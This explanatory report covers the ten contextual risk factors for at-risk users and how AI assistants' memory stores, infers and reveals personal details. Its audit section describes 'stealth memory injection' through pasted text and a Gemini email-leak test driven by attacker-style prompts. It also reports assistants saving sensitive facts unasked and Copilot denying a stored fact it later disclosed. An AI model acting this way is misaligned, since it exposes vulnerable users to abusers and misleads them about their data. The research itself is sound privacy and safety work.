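# Which contextual risk factors predict harm from memory and personalisation in AI assistants

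## At-risk users and the ten contextual risk factors

Digital safety is a person's security, privacy and safety from abuse when using technology. Threats to it include hacked email accounts, leaked photographs and former partners who track someone through their phone. Anyone can face these threats, but researchers use the term "at-risk users" for people who are more likely to be attacked or who suffer more harm from the same attack. An activist under government surveillance is at risk, as is someone in a homeless shelter whose phone goes missing, along with the login codes for their accounts.

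A contextual risk factor is a circumstance that makes someone an at-risk user. Warford, Matthews and colleagues (2022) identified ten of these factors by reviewing 95 earlier papers. They define at-risk users by the chance of an attack and the severity of the harm, and a factor may affect only one of these. Bellini, Tseng and colleagues (2023) use the same definition in their review of how to conduct research with at-risk users safely. In this literature, "attacker" includes people who cause harm without meaning to.

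These ideas matter for AI assistants (general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot) because they now have memory, which means they keep information from one conversation and use it in later ones. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, gives the example of someone who asks for help with a work trip to Singapore. ChatGPT has stored from earlier chats that this person photographs wildlife and can't sleep without strong air conditioning, and it uses this to plan the trip. After the trip, the memory changes from "going" to "went", and a request for takeaway food brings up restaurants near home. A summary page shows the main things ChatGPT has stored about the user.

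Suppose the account belongs to a woman who has left a violent partner, and he still knows the password. He could learn roughly where she lives by opening the summary page or asking the assistant where to get dinner. This example is hypothetical, but survivors do worry about such exposure. *Supporting the Digital Safety of At-Risk Users* (Matthews, Bursztein and colleagues, 2025), an account of more than nine years of work at Google, reports that survivors living apart from an abuser took great care to hide their contact details, their rough location and even their employer's name.

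### How the researchers built the framework

Before the 2022 review, researchers had mostly studied at-risk populations one at a time, and many ended their papers by asking designers to keep that population in mind. These requests can conflict, as Matthews and colleagues illustrate with browsing history. A survivor whose partner checks her phone may need to delete only one entry, because an empty history could provoke him, while an activist facing detention may need to wipe everything at once. Warford's team looked for circumstances that recur across populations, so that designers could consider ten factors rather than several dozen groups.

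The team first collected all 6,534 papers published from 2016 to 2020 at eight conferences in security, privacy and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers). Three researchers read the titles and abstracts independently and marked anything even slightly relevant. They dropped the papers nobody marked, and a fourth researcher reviewed those with only one mark, which left 127. Team members with long experience of at-risk populations added 12 more, from other sources or other years, to widen the range of people covered. After reading these 139 papers more closely, the team kept 95.

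To decide what counted as a risk factor, the researchers wrote a codebook, a set of defined themes for labelling each text. They drafted lists of populations and factors, chose 27 papers that together covered every item, and revised the categories as they read. They coded each population separately, so a study that interviewed both refugees and their caseworkers counted twice. Two researchers then independently coded a random fifth of the remaining papers, settled their disagreements, and did the same with another fifth. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. After the second round, the values for the risk factors, and for the protective practices that make up the other half of the framework, ranged from 0.88 to 1.00, above the customary threshold of 0.8.

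Such high agreement means trained readers recognise "prominence" or "marginalisation" in a paper in much the same way. It is not evidence that the ten factors are complete or that they can predict harm. Seven experts who had worked with at-risk populations also read a draft and judged the framework sound and useful.

The main product is a large table that pairs 31 categories of people, such as teenagers, sex workers, refugees and crowd workers, with the ten factors. A black circle marks each pairing that at least one paper reported, so the table can't show how common or how strong a factor is.

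An older preprint of *SoK* (Warford, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) still circulates. It covered 85 papers, fewer than the published version, and called one factor "oppression or stigmatization" instead of "marginalization". The extra papers changed some of the wording but not the number of factors (ten) or population categories (31), which is mild evidence that the list had settled, at least for this body of literature.

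### The ten factors

Warford and colleagues sort the factors into three groups: societal factors, relationships and personal circumstances.

| Group | Factor | What raises the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Legal or political | A government, its laws or political affairs expose people to surveillance or other attacks | Sudan's government shut off mobile data in 2019 to hinder activists |
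| Societal | Marginalisation | Society at large mistreats or excludes people over their identity or experiences | Attackers threaten to "out" transgender people |
| Societal | Social norms | Informal rules limit a person's options and clash with what designers expect | Families in South Asia expect women to share their phones |
| Relationships | Relationship with the attacker | The attacker knows the target personally | An abusive partner puts spyware on a survivor's phone |
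| Relationships | Reliance on a third party | A person gives up privacy to get help or care | Refugees share passwords with caseworkers |
| Relationships | Access to other at-risk users | A person offers attackers a route to somebody else | Abusers target a survivor's children to get back to the survivor |
| Personal | Prominence | A person stands out, through fame or some noticeable attribute | National political campaigns face more focused attacks than local ones |
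| Personal | Resource or time constraints | A person is unusually short of money, devices, connectivity or time | People on low incomes keep old phones that no longer get security updates |
| Personal | Underserved accessibility needs | Technology fails to meet a need that comes from disability, neurodiversity, language or age | Refugees learning English struggle to tell a scam call from a real one |
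| Personal | Access to a sensitive resource | A person can reach data, credentials or money, usually through work | Emergency department staff can open patients' medical records |

The main danger in the legal and political cases comes from an imbalance of power. A state can seize a phone, pose as someone the target trusts, or force a telephone company to bypass its own security, and the target may end up detained or deported. In cases of marginalisation, hostility can come from anyone, often through an anonymous account, rather than from a central attacker. Some of the harm is unintentional, as with many of the everyday racial slights that people described to researchers. Stigma also exposes people to blackmail. In conservative regions, blackmailers may threaten to damage a woman's reputation by leaking chat logs between her and a man. Software can also cause harm directly, for example when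 an automated gender recognition system misgenders a transgender person.

Social norms can harm people even when nobody is hostile to them. A designer may assume that each device has one user, or that everyone knows which facts to keep secret, when this isn't true for some people. Refugees in the United States did not at first realise how sensitive a Social Security number is, which left them open to financial harm until they learned.

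Two of the relationship factors, relationship with the attacker and reliance on a third party, differ in the other person's intention. An abusive husband and a devoted daughter may both have the password to somebody's email. The husband is an attacker, and what he does with the password is an intimate threat, a term that Warford's team took from Karen Levy and Bruce Schneier. Intimate attackers may have physical access to the target's devices, authority over the target and detailed knowledge to exploit. The daughter is a third party her parent relies on. She means well, but she sees things her parent might prefer to keep private, she gives attackers another way in, and an impostor can pretend to be her. The third party may also be a stranger. People with visual impairments who sent photographs to online workers for description worried that a credit card might be in the picture.

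Access to a sensitive resource is also easy to confuse with access to other at-risk users, and journalists have both. An attacker may want the financial records on a reporter's laptop or the identity of the source who supplied them.

The personal circumstances are broader than their names suggest. Prominence includes outspokenness and good looks as well as celebrity. Constraint can mean a lack of time. Emergency department staff, for example, reuse passwords and rely on unsecured personal devices because patients can't wait. Accessibility can involve memory. Some older adults with mild cognitive impairment had trouble remembering whether they had made a particular purchase, which made it hard to tell an attack from a memory lapse.

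### Targeting, and how factors combine

Warford and colleagues distinguish two patterns of attack. In diffuse targeting, attackers go after anyone in a population, or the whole population at once. In focused targeting, they pursue a particular person, "often with intense motivation". The three relationship factors and prominence tended to be associated with focused targeting, and the other six factors with diffuse targeting.

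This split is only a tendency. The paper groups access to a sensitive resource with the factors that attract diffuse attacks, but its examples include fraud aimed at executives who can approve wire transfers, which seems focused. Its design advice also lists legal or political risk among the factors that bring "focused and/or sophisticated attackers". The distinction is still useful for thinking about memory. An assistant's memory amounts to a file on one person, and a stalker would probably value such a file more than a crowd that harasses strangers would.

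Most of the populations in the table had more than one factor, and the authors describe three ways in which factors combined.

Prominence affected the kind of attack people faced. Many transgender people reported marginalisation, but transgender activists, who were more visible, drew highly targeted hate and harassment. A lack of money or time mostly affected what happened after an attack. Survivors of partner abuse were mainly in danger from the abuser, but those on low incomes had particular difficulty protecting their own and their children's digital lives. Matthews and colleagues also report that people in homeless shelters could need years to recover from identity theft or an online scam.

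The remaining combination is closer to cause and effect, because an unmet accessibility need can lead people to rely on a third party. Older adults with mild cognitive impairment, for example, forgot their passwords, so they gave them to caregivers. Children, teenagers, refugees and people with visual impairments also tended to have both factors.

Warford's team offer these as illustrations because the papers they reviewed had not examined combinations of factors deeply enough for a proper synthesis. The framework therefore doesn't imply that having two factors makes a person twice as unsafe. Warford's doctoral thesis, *Real-World Security for At-Risk Users*, later examined one combination through interviews with entertainment journalists, whose job requires a public presence. This presence often led to severe harassment, particularly for those who were also marginalised. The journalists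 saw harassment as an unavoidable part of the job and thought there was little point in doing anything except trying to ignore it. Support from employers and colleagues was essential to coping.

### Gaps in the underlying literature

A blank cell in the big table means that the reviewed papers did not report the factor for that population, so the factor may still be present. Several marginalised groups have a circle only for marginalisation, which Warford and colleagues attribute to studies with a narrow focus. Members of these groups may also have abusive partners or run short of money.

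The narrow geographic range of the studies is a larger problem. Of the 95 papers, 48 had participants from the United States only, and 68% had participants from Western countries only. This probably affects the social norms factor most, because that factor depends on how far users' lives differ from what designers expect, and the difference is likely to be greatest in places where few of these researchers worked. The paper suggests that studies in other regions could find new risks, or even new factors.

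The review also covered only computer science venues, so it missed most social science on the same people. Celebrities and estate agents, whom the press often describes as at risk, did not appear in the research from those venues. Five of the ten authors worked at Google, which now makes one of the assistants in question, and much of the follow-up research also comes from Google. That is no reason to distrust the coding, but an independent replication would be welcome.

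### What later work added

Matthews and colleagues, all current or former Google employees, restate the ten factors with small changes. For instance, access to a sensitive resource now includes being wealthy, and they say the list is not exhaustive. More importantly, they add that the factors are "temporary or ongoing circumstances", which means that a person can become at-risk suddenly, such as when a relationship turns abusive, a post goes viral or they lose a job. Many of the content creators they studied had shared personal details while their audiences were small, and could not take those details back after becoming well known. A long-lived assistant memory could plausibly create the same problem, since people may tell an assistant things that are safe to share at the time but become dangerous later.

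Needs also vary among people with the same risk factor. In an earlier study with survivors of partner abuse, the Google group distinguished three phases, which were living under the abuser's physical control, escaping, and living apart. For a survivor who lives apart from the abuser, one of the first things the group would recommend is two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It may not protect someone whose abuser can pick up the phone that receives the code.

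If circumstances change this easily, at-risk users cannot be a small, fixed minority. Heung, Weizenegger and colleagues (2026) support this view in *Who Is At Risk?*, a survey that asked 5,001 American adults about all ten factors and found that 85% identified with at least one. Having at least one factor therefore does little by itself to identify who needs help, so that must depend on which factors a person has and how they combine.

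Matthews and colleagues also offer designers a description of four states that a user may be in (prevention, monitoring, active event and recovery) and 20 accompanying design principles. They developed these from practice inside Google and acknowledge that academic rigour was not their focus. They decline to call any of it best practice because they think the field isn't ready for that. They leave some questions for future research, including how generative AI, the technology behind assistants, might increase or reduce the risks that at-risk groups face.

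## What assistants store, infer and reveal about their users

How much assistants add to these risks depends partly on what happens to the things users tell them. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT whether she can end a joint tenancy early and explains, "I am thinking of leaving my husband". She only wants an answer about the lease, but ChatGPT may keep her remark in more than one form, and the remark could resurface months later in an answer about something else, in a web search or in an email.

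### From the chat into memory

A remark stays in the chat until the user deletes it, and anyone who opens the account can read it. An old email carries much the same risk.

ChatGPT may also turn the remark into a saved memory, a note such as "User is considering leaving her husband". When OpenAI launched saved memories in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote these notes during a conversation and used them in later ones. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the notes are stored separately from the chat history, so deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete the note that came from it.

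In April 2025 OpenAI added chat-history memory. A background process, which the company calls "dreaming", goes through past conversations and selects what to carry forward without the user asking. OpenAI built it to synthesise material from many conversations. In a hypothetical case, it could combine the remark about the husband with a question about rental deposits and another about schools in a different town. The synthesis might describe a plan to move out even if none of the chats did.

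Dreaming at first supplemented ChatGPT's list of saved memories. In June 2026 OpenAI made it the foundation of ChatGPT's memory, so ChatGPT now continually updates an account of the user's circumstances. Paying subscribers in the United States got the new system first, with twice the previous memory capacity, and OpenAI planned to extend it to free users and other countries over the following weeks. Some users can switch back to the older list. What ChatGPT can draw from past chats has no separate storage limit.

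Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, factual recall rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the 2026 one, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. OpenAI counts an instruction not to mention a particular person again as a preference, so the remaining 28.7% failure rate is concerning, though the overall figure doesn't show how often that kind of instruction fails.

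Users can correct the memory summary page, but OpenAI says it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. The woman could open this page, see nothing about her marriage and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had not kept the remark. If she found it there, choosing "Don't mention this again" would reduce future references to it but would not delete the source. To remove the remark completely, she would have to delete the summary entry, any saved memory and the original chat, then check her uploaded files and connected apps for copies.

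### ChatGPT starts most memories itself

Users can ask ChatGPT to remember something, but they seldom do. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, an online research panel. The participants requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them. Sixty-five participants had at least one memory entry.

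The exported data links each entry to the message that prompted it, so the team could check whether the user had asked for it. They searched these messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 of the 2,050 messages (4%) contained one. ChatGPT added the other 96% of entries without a detectable request.

The phrases the paper lists are in English, and most participants lived in Europe, so the search may have missed requests in other languages. It would have to have missed a great many to change the result. The result is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's account that saved memories relied on strong cues. Presumably a user's plain statement about themselves was often a strong enough cue. The study also covers the older saved-memory system. The June 2026 design updates memory automatically, so users probably initiate an even smaller share of memories now.

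Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the contents of each entry. It found personal data in 28% of entries, and 7% contained "special category" data, such as health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly. These figures are rough, because the model's labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. Among participants, 54% had at least one special-category item in memory, and 35% had health information there.

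The same model classified 52% of entries as describing the user's psychology, and its labels matched the human annotators' 93% of the time. Most of these entries concerned lasting desires and intentions rather than passing moods. One recorded that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Another, which recorded one of the ten risk factors, noted that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to doctors.

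At the time of the study, OpenAI said in its documentation that ChatGPT was trained not to store sensitive information proactively, so the researchers saw a gap between policy and practice. OpenAI now acknowledges on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

The entries were mostly accurate. A model judge with access to each user's whole history rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries in the last group probably had support in uploaded files, which the judge couldn't access. Others went beyond what the user had typed. For example, a request for "bands like Nirvana" became a note that the user likes Nirvana. That mistake is harmless, but a similar one could turn a question about a sister's divorce into a note that the user is getting divorced.

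The wording of a query affects what a memory entry attributes to the user. The team trained and prompted smaller models to rewrite sensitive queries in an impersonal form, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became a request for quitting strategies. More than 94% of the rewritten queries no longer tied the sensitive information to the person asking. The woman in the example could likewise ask how joint tenancies work when a couple separates. However, this research focused on saved memories, and a process that reads many chats together might still connect an impersonal question to her.

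### How a disclosure comes back out

ChatGPT searches a user's history only when this is likely to improve the answer. A question about boiling eggs should therefore not draw on past chats about the user's marriage, though a request for help with next year's family budget might. A "Sources" button under a personalised answer can show the chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to it, but OpenAI cautions that it may not show every factor.

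A stored fact can also leave the chat through a web search. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT rewrites a question into one or more search queries, which may draw on relevant saved memories, and sends them to outside search providers. If a user has mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, a question about nearby restaurants can become a search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. Similarly, a request for a good lawyer could become a search for divorce lawyers in the woman's city. OpenAI doesn't pass on her account details or IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), so the search provider would have trouble identifying her, though someone looking over her shoulder at the results would have less.

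Connected apps give assistants access to more kinds of personal information. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list several such connections. In May, ChatGPT began using connected Gmail accounts to answer paying users. Adults in the United States could connect health records from July. In August, a plugin for some Mac users let ChatGPT's task-running features search their text messages, and by the end of October users on every plan could connect iCloud mail and calendars. Emails and texts also bring in information from non-users, people who don't use the assistant themselves. For example, if a user's sister emails to offer her spare room, ChatGPT may have access to that offer even though she never shared it with ChatGPT.

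These connections are optional. For new health connections, OpenAI changed the default in September so that ChatGPT can use the data when relevant without asking each time. It asks only before sensitive actions, such as emailing someone a training plan based on the data. Disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't remove chats that have already used the app's content.

Information can also leave through connected apps. Since June, paying users who have connected Gmail or Outlook have been able to send email from within a ChatGPT chat on the web. ChatGPT writes a draft and the user decides whether to send it, which is a safeguard if the user reads the draft. In September, OpenAI began offering some subscribers "dots", which are agents (assistants that carry out tasks as well as answer questions). Dots keep working on a goal between conversations and use whichever apps the user has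 connected. Agents have more occasions to use a remembered fact when nobody is watching.

### Location

ChatGPT can get a user's location from the device, the internet connection or what the user has typed. Device location sharing was introduced in March 2026 and is off by default. Turning it on also shares the user's precise location, which can be as exact as a street address, but phone users can choose to share only their approximate location.

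OpenAI deletes the precise location after using it for a response and does not store it separately, but the response stays in the chat history until the user deletes the conversation. That includes the names of any nearby cafés ChatGPT suggested and any maps, though the maps don't keep the user's exact position. One list of cafés reveals little, but a pharmacy, a late-night takeaway and a dry cleaner from different weeks could narrow someone's home down to a few streets. This risk follows from how the feature works, and it matters most to people hiding from someone who can open the account.

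Leaving device location sharing off only partly limits what ChatGPT knows about a user's location. ChatGPT still estimates a general area, such as a city, from the IP address and may send it to search providers. Memory can also supply a location, as in OpenAI's takeaway example, where ChatGPT starts from a named neighbourhood in California. The device location setting does not affect a home area that ChatGPT picked up from earlier chats.

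### How the assistants compare

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested memory in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika in June and July 2026. All five had memory on by default. The researchers had also considered Meta AI, which offered long-term memory in early 2026 but dropped it during the study. Because these products can change within weeks, the comparison describes them only as they were when tested.

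The team invented two people and gave each about 83 personal attributes, ranging from a favourite food to a divorce, drug use and an experience of domestic violence. They chose rare values that an assistant could not easily guess, then supplied these facts to free accounts in two ways. In the ordinary condition, the invented user asked for help with everyday tasks and mentioned the facts in passing, with typing errors, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the other condition, which the team calls "stealth memory injection", the user pasted in a document or email containing phrases such as "remember" and asked for a summary or a rewrite.

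Next, the researchers tried to retrieve the facts. They opened the memory page where there was one, asked "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each attribute. They also used indirect prompts, such as a task that required the fact, an unfinished sentence to complete within 60 seconds, or a scenario with a false claim of authority. They ran these tests first with everything in place, then with the chats deleted, and finally with both chats and memory deleted. The audit took about 3,800 sessions. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, judged whether each reply disclosed the fact, and its judgements matched human ones on 99% of a sample of 500.

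| Assistant | Facts stored after ordinary chats | Facts on the visible memory page | Facts stored after pasted text | Direct questions that revealed the fact, memory kept | Direct questions that revealed the fact, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 84.3% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 44.6% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 65.1% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
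| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 47.0% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | about 47% | about 26% | 13.4% |

The figures come from the ordinary condition, except those in the column on pasted text. The approximate Replika figures are derived from the averages that Jarin and colleagues report. A fact counts as stored if, after the researchers deleted the chats, it appeared at least once on the memory page or in a reply to a direct question. Because one appearance is enough, ChatGPT could store 80.7% of the facts yet reveal the right one in only 35.0% of its replies to direct questions. The invented users confided far more than most people do, so the percentages describe what happens to information once a user discloses it, not how much a typical account contains.

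The treatment of sensitive topics varied a great deal, and an assistant's caution on one topic was a poor guide to its handling of another. After ordinary chats, ChatGPT stored every item in the category of sensitive events, which includes divorce, infidelity and domestic violence, and so covers the remark about leaving a husband. Gemini stored none of these events after ordinary chats but all of them after pasted text. Claude stored the fewest facts overall but kept every financial one. In the pasted-text condition, Claude acknowledged saving only 3.0% of the health items, compared with 69.7% for Gemini and 80.3% for ChatGPT.

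Pasted text raised storage in every assistant except Replika, with the largest rise in Copilot. Claude went from storing no identifiers, such as legal names and phone numbers, to storing half of them. The word "remember" may not explain the whole increase, because the pasted documents also put many facts into a single message and the sessions were shorter. The cause hardly matters for an ordinary user, since pasting in a friend's long email and asking for help replying reproduces most of these conditions.

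#### What users can see

The audit's best-known figure, from its abstract, is that users can see "around 20%" less information than the assistants store. The abstract's wording could also mean that users see only a fifth of it, but the results section supports the first reading. After ordinary chats, the share of the 83 attributes shown on the visible memory page was on average 21.2 percentage points lower than the share revealed by asking about each attribute directly. With pasted text, the gap was 25.5 points.

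On average, the memory pages showed about 21% of the attributes and direct questions uncovered about 42%, so users could see roughly half of what careful questioning would reveal. The gap varied widely between assistants. Claude had none after ordinary chats, whereas Gemini and Copilot displayed nothing but still answered questions about roughly a third of the attributes.

Jarin and colleagues infer that such facts are stored in an internal memory that users can't see. That is plausible, though some of the answers may have come from deleted chats that the companies had not yet removed from their systems. Either way, a blank memory page is weak evidence that no information about the user is stored.

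Asking an assistant what it has stored is also an unreliable way to find out. When the researchers asked Copilot directly for one invented user's date of birth, it replied that it had none stored, then disclosed the date in response to an indirect prompt. Replika revealed health facts when a task called for them but not when asked about them directly. The researchers describe their indirect prompts as fairly basic, so a more skilled questioner might extract more.

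#### What survives deletion

The researchers deleted both chats and memory, waited 48 hours and asked again. All five assistants still revealed something in at least one condition. Claude and Gemini did best, and ChatGPT did worst on average. The surviving facts included an estrangement from parents, ulcerative colitis and moving in with a partner. An assistant could guess a relationship status, but it is unlikely to have guessed ulcerative colitis.

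The changes after deletion are more informative than the final figures. In the ordinary condition, ChatGPT's figure fell only from 35.0% to 26.7%, and Copilot's from 24.8% to 23.8%. After pasted text, however, Copilot's fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the test used only two invented people and Copilot's results varied so much. Some deletions may have taken effect faster than others.

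Timing is also the main defence available to OpenAI, which acknowledges that deletion can take time to spread through its systems and that it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. When a user turns off chat-history memory, the company schedules the derived information for deletion within 30 days. The audit therefore shows that deleted facts can appear in ChatGPT's answers two days later, not that ChatGPT keeps them permanently. Even a two-day delay matters to someone whose partner will pick up their phone that night. The researchers also used free accounts while OpenAI was still extending the June design, and they cleared ChatGPT's memory through the older saved-memories list. Results for the new design could differ in either direction.

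#### What reached an email recipient

In the last test, the researchers gave Gemini access to email and checked whether messages to an outside recipient contained remembered facts that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the attributes, or 71%, reached the recipient at least once. These included a home address, a mother's maiden name, treatment after a miscarriage, and the story of coming out as gay and losing an inheritance. Identifiers such as passport numbers leaked less often, at a rate of about 10%.

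Ordinary emails would probably leak much less than this. The account had all its memory features switched on, its facts came from pasted text, and the prompts were of the kind an attacker might plant in a web page or a careless user might paste in. The authors call it a proof of concept. They tested only Gemini because the other assistants did not complete tasks such as sending an email on their own. That result is weak evidence about paid ChatGPT accounts, where users can send email from a chat. The finding that a filter for identity numbers can work well and still let through the facts that would do the most harm does apply more widely.

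### Why asking differs from scrolling

Before assistants had memory, someone who got into an account could already read every chat. Memory adds to the risk largely by making sensitive information easier to find. Suppose a husband has his wife's unlocked laptop for ten minutes, and she has mentioned leaving him in a chat about tenancy law, among several hundred others. ChatGPT's search box would help only if he guessed the right words. With memory, he can type "What have I been worried about lately?" and get a short reply that draws on many chats and perhaps on her email, even if he suspected nothing beforehand.

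Someone snooping through another person's assistant would learn more by asking specific questions. Across the five assistants in the audit, asking generally what they remembered revealed about 23% of the attributes, while asking about each attribute revealed about 42%. For ChatGPT, the figures were 31% and 71%. A stranger wouldn't know what to ask about, but a husband knows his wife's sister's name, the town the sister lives in and the date the lease runs out. The audit did not test human snoopers, but its results suggest that an assistant's memory is more useful to an attacker who knows the target intimately.

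A summary also changes what he learns. In the chat he would see her own words, with the date and the surrounding text. She may have typed them after an argument in February and changed her mind by March. A memory can present them as an unqualified statement of what she intends now. OpenAI designed dreaming to keep such statements current, but it can only use what people tell the assistant, and few people go back to tell it that their marriage has improved. He could act on something that is no longer true, or on one of the weakly supported inferences that Dash and colleagues found.

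He can also ask without leaving the question in her history. Temporary chats don't appear there, and since August 2026 they have had an option to use the account's existing memories.

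## What it takes for a factor to predict harm

One of the ten factors is a relationship with the attacker, and a clear case is a husband who questions his wife's assistant. People who say this factor predicts harm from assistant memory could mean any of three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim about a risk factor is that researchers reported it among people who had been harmed or feared harm. A stronger claim is that the factor is associated with harm, meaning that people with it are harmed more often or more severely than people without it. The strongest is that forecasts of who will be harmed are more accurate when they include the factor than when they use other facts alone.

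The large table by Warford and colleagues supports only the weakest claim, because a single study is enough to put a circle in it. The table also has no entries for people without the factor, which are needed to establish an association. Researchers who interview survivors of partner abuse will always find that the survivors knew their attackers, because they chose them on that basis. They can learn in detail how an abuser gets into a phone, but not how often this happens to people in general.

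### Surveys that compare groups

To find out whether a factor is associated with harm, researchers have to ask people with and without it the same questions. The surveys below did roughly this, but for online abuse in general rather than abuse through assistants.

In the largest survey, Thomas, Akhawe and colleagues (*Hate, Harassment, and the Changing Landscape of Online Abuse*, 2021) asked 50,000 people in 22 countries between 2016 and 2018 which of 13 kinds of abuse, from insults to spyware, they had experienced online. Turner, Finkelhor and colleagues (*Prevalence of Technology-Facilitated Abuse Among Sexual and Gender Minority Youths*, 2024) asked 2,510 Americans aged 18 to 28 about abuse before they turned 18. Their broad definition included unwanted sexual questions as well as cyberstalking and threats to share intimate pictures.

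Herbert, Becker and colleagues (2022), in *Digital Security — A Question of Perspective*, commissioned telephone interviews with 1,003 people in Germany in late 2021, about 250 from each of four at-risk groups. The newest figures are from a January 2026 survey of 10,000 American women by Incogni (2026), a company that sells privacy services, and the National Organization for Women. Its results below are from SecurityBrief US's *Survey finds sharp rise in online abuse of US women* (2026).

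| Survey | Harm | Group with a possible risk factor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | Any online hate or harassment | LGBTQ+ people: 60% | Other people: 41% |
| Thomas and colleagues | Severe forms, such as stalking | LGBTQ+ people: 37% | Other people: 20% |
| Thomas and colleagues | Account hacked by someone they knew | LGBTQ+ people: 7% | Other people: 5% |
| Turner and colleagues | Technology-facilitated abuse before 18 | Non-heterosexual women: 55.3%; non-heterosexual men: 25.1%; transgender and nonbinary people: 53.4% | Heterosexual women: 36.9%; heterosexual men: 12.9% |
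| Herbert and colleagues | At least one cybercrime incident | Migration background: 72%; teenagers: 54%; low formal education: 54%; people over 70: 42% | General public, in a separate survey: 29% |
| Incogni | Any online abuse | LGBTQ+ women: 55% | All women: 27% |

LGBTQ+ respondents reported more abuse in all three surveys that identified them, which is good evidence that marginalisation is associated with online abuse. After Thomas and colleagues controlled for age, gender, country and social media use, LGBTQ+ people still had 1.86 times the odds of experiencing any abuse. The odds are the number of people who experienced abuse divided by the number who did not.

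The gap varies with the kind of abuse. It was wide for sexual harassment (13% against 5%) but only two percentage points for having an account hacked by someone the victim knew. Thomas and colleagues also cite an American survey by the research institute Data & Society, in which LGBTQ+ people were more likely to face 18 of 20 kinds of harassment. The two exceptions were account hijacking and tracking, which are probably the most similar of the 20 to opening somebody else's assistant. Thomas and colleagues point out that these two overlap with ordinary cybercrime and advertising, which may hide a real difference. Even so, the 60% figure can't be used to estimate how often someone snoops through an LGBTQ+ person's chats.

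Whether younger or older people are at greater risk can depend on the type of harm. In the Thomas survey, adults under 25 had about four times the odds of online abuse of people over 65. But older people were at greater risk from phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and malicious attachments. *Who is targeted by email-based phishing and malware?* (Simoiu, Zand and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1.2 billion such emails to Gmail users over five months and found that people over 65 had 1.5 times the risk of the youngest adults.

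Marginalisation may also change why people face abuse without changing how often they do. Thomas and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in overall rates of abuse between white, Black and Hispanic respondents in the United States. But in a 2017 Pew Research Center survey they cite, 25% of Black adults attributed harassment to their race or ethnicity, compared with 3% of white adults.

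Comparisons between surveys are much less reliable than comparisons within one. Four surveys from 2016 to 2018 put the share of Americans who had experienced any online abuse at between 35% and 53%, partly because researchers ask about different things. Mumford, Maitra and colleagues (2023), in *Technology-Facilitated Abuse of Young Adults in the United States*, measured 27 forms of abuse, about twice as many as Thomas's team. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms*, say the field still lacks practical standardised measures. Rates also change with events. ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024) records a four-point rise in severe harassment in a single year, dominated by a surge in antisemitism after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

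Herbert and colleagues took their 29% figure for Germany from a web survey by the country's information security office, and they warn that people who answer web surveys may be more digitally skilled and better protected than other people. The differences among their own four groups are safer to use, but some of the gap may reflect how much technology people use. People with migration backgrounds used 3.4 types of device on average, while older adults used 2.3.

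All of these comparisons concern identity, age or background. They leave out several other factors, including reliance on a third party and access to a sensitive resource. Evidence on risk factors for technology-facilitated violence against women is also limited, according to *A Baseline Quantitative Analysis of Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence Against Women with Disabilities*, a May 2026 paper on South Africa, perhaps because studies often lack the sample size and diversity to examine them.

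### Why an association may not help a forecaster

A factor can raise the risk of a rare harm and still leave that harm unlikely for nearly everyone with the factor. If someone had used the Thomas survey to predict whose account an acquaintance would hack, and had flagged every LGBTQ+ respondent, the prediction would have been wrong for 93 of every 100 people flagged. It would also have missed most of the real cases, because only 7% of respondents identified as LGBTQ+.

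A factor may also add little to what the forecaster already knows. In the survey by Turner and colleagues, transgender and nonbinary people had 7.7 times the odds of abuse that heterosexual men had. After the researchers adjusted for sexual abuse, bullying, maltreatment and other adversity before the age of 13, the figure fell to 3.5 and was no longer statistically significant. For non-heterosexual men it fell from 2.3 to 1.5, which was also not significant. For non-heterosexual women it fell from 8.3 to 5.9, which is still high. The transgender and nonbinary group had only 57 members, so its estimates are rough.

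If we already know that a boy suffered early abuse or bullying, learning that he is gay therefore adds little to our estimate of his risk. But hostility towards gay and transgender children may begin with bullying, with online abuse following later. Marginalisation would then be a cause of the online abuse even though it added nothing to the prediction.

Past attacks may be more useful for predicting harm than most of the ten factors. Simoiu and colleagues found that Gmail users whose details had leaked in an earlier data breach had more than five times the odds of receiving phishing or malware. Warford's team deliberately did not count being the target of an attack as a risk factor in its own right. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why people become targets, but it leaves out information that is important for prediction.

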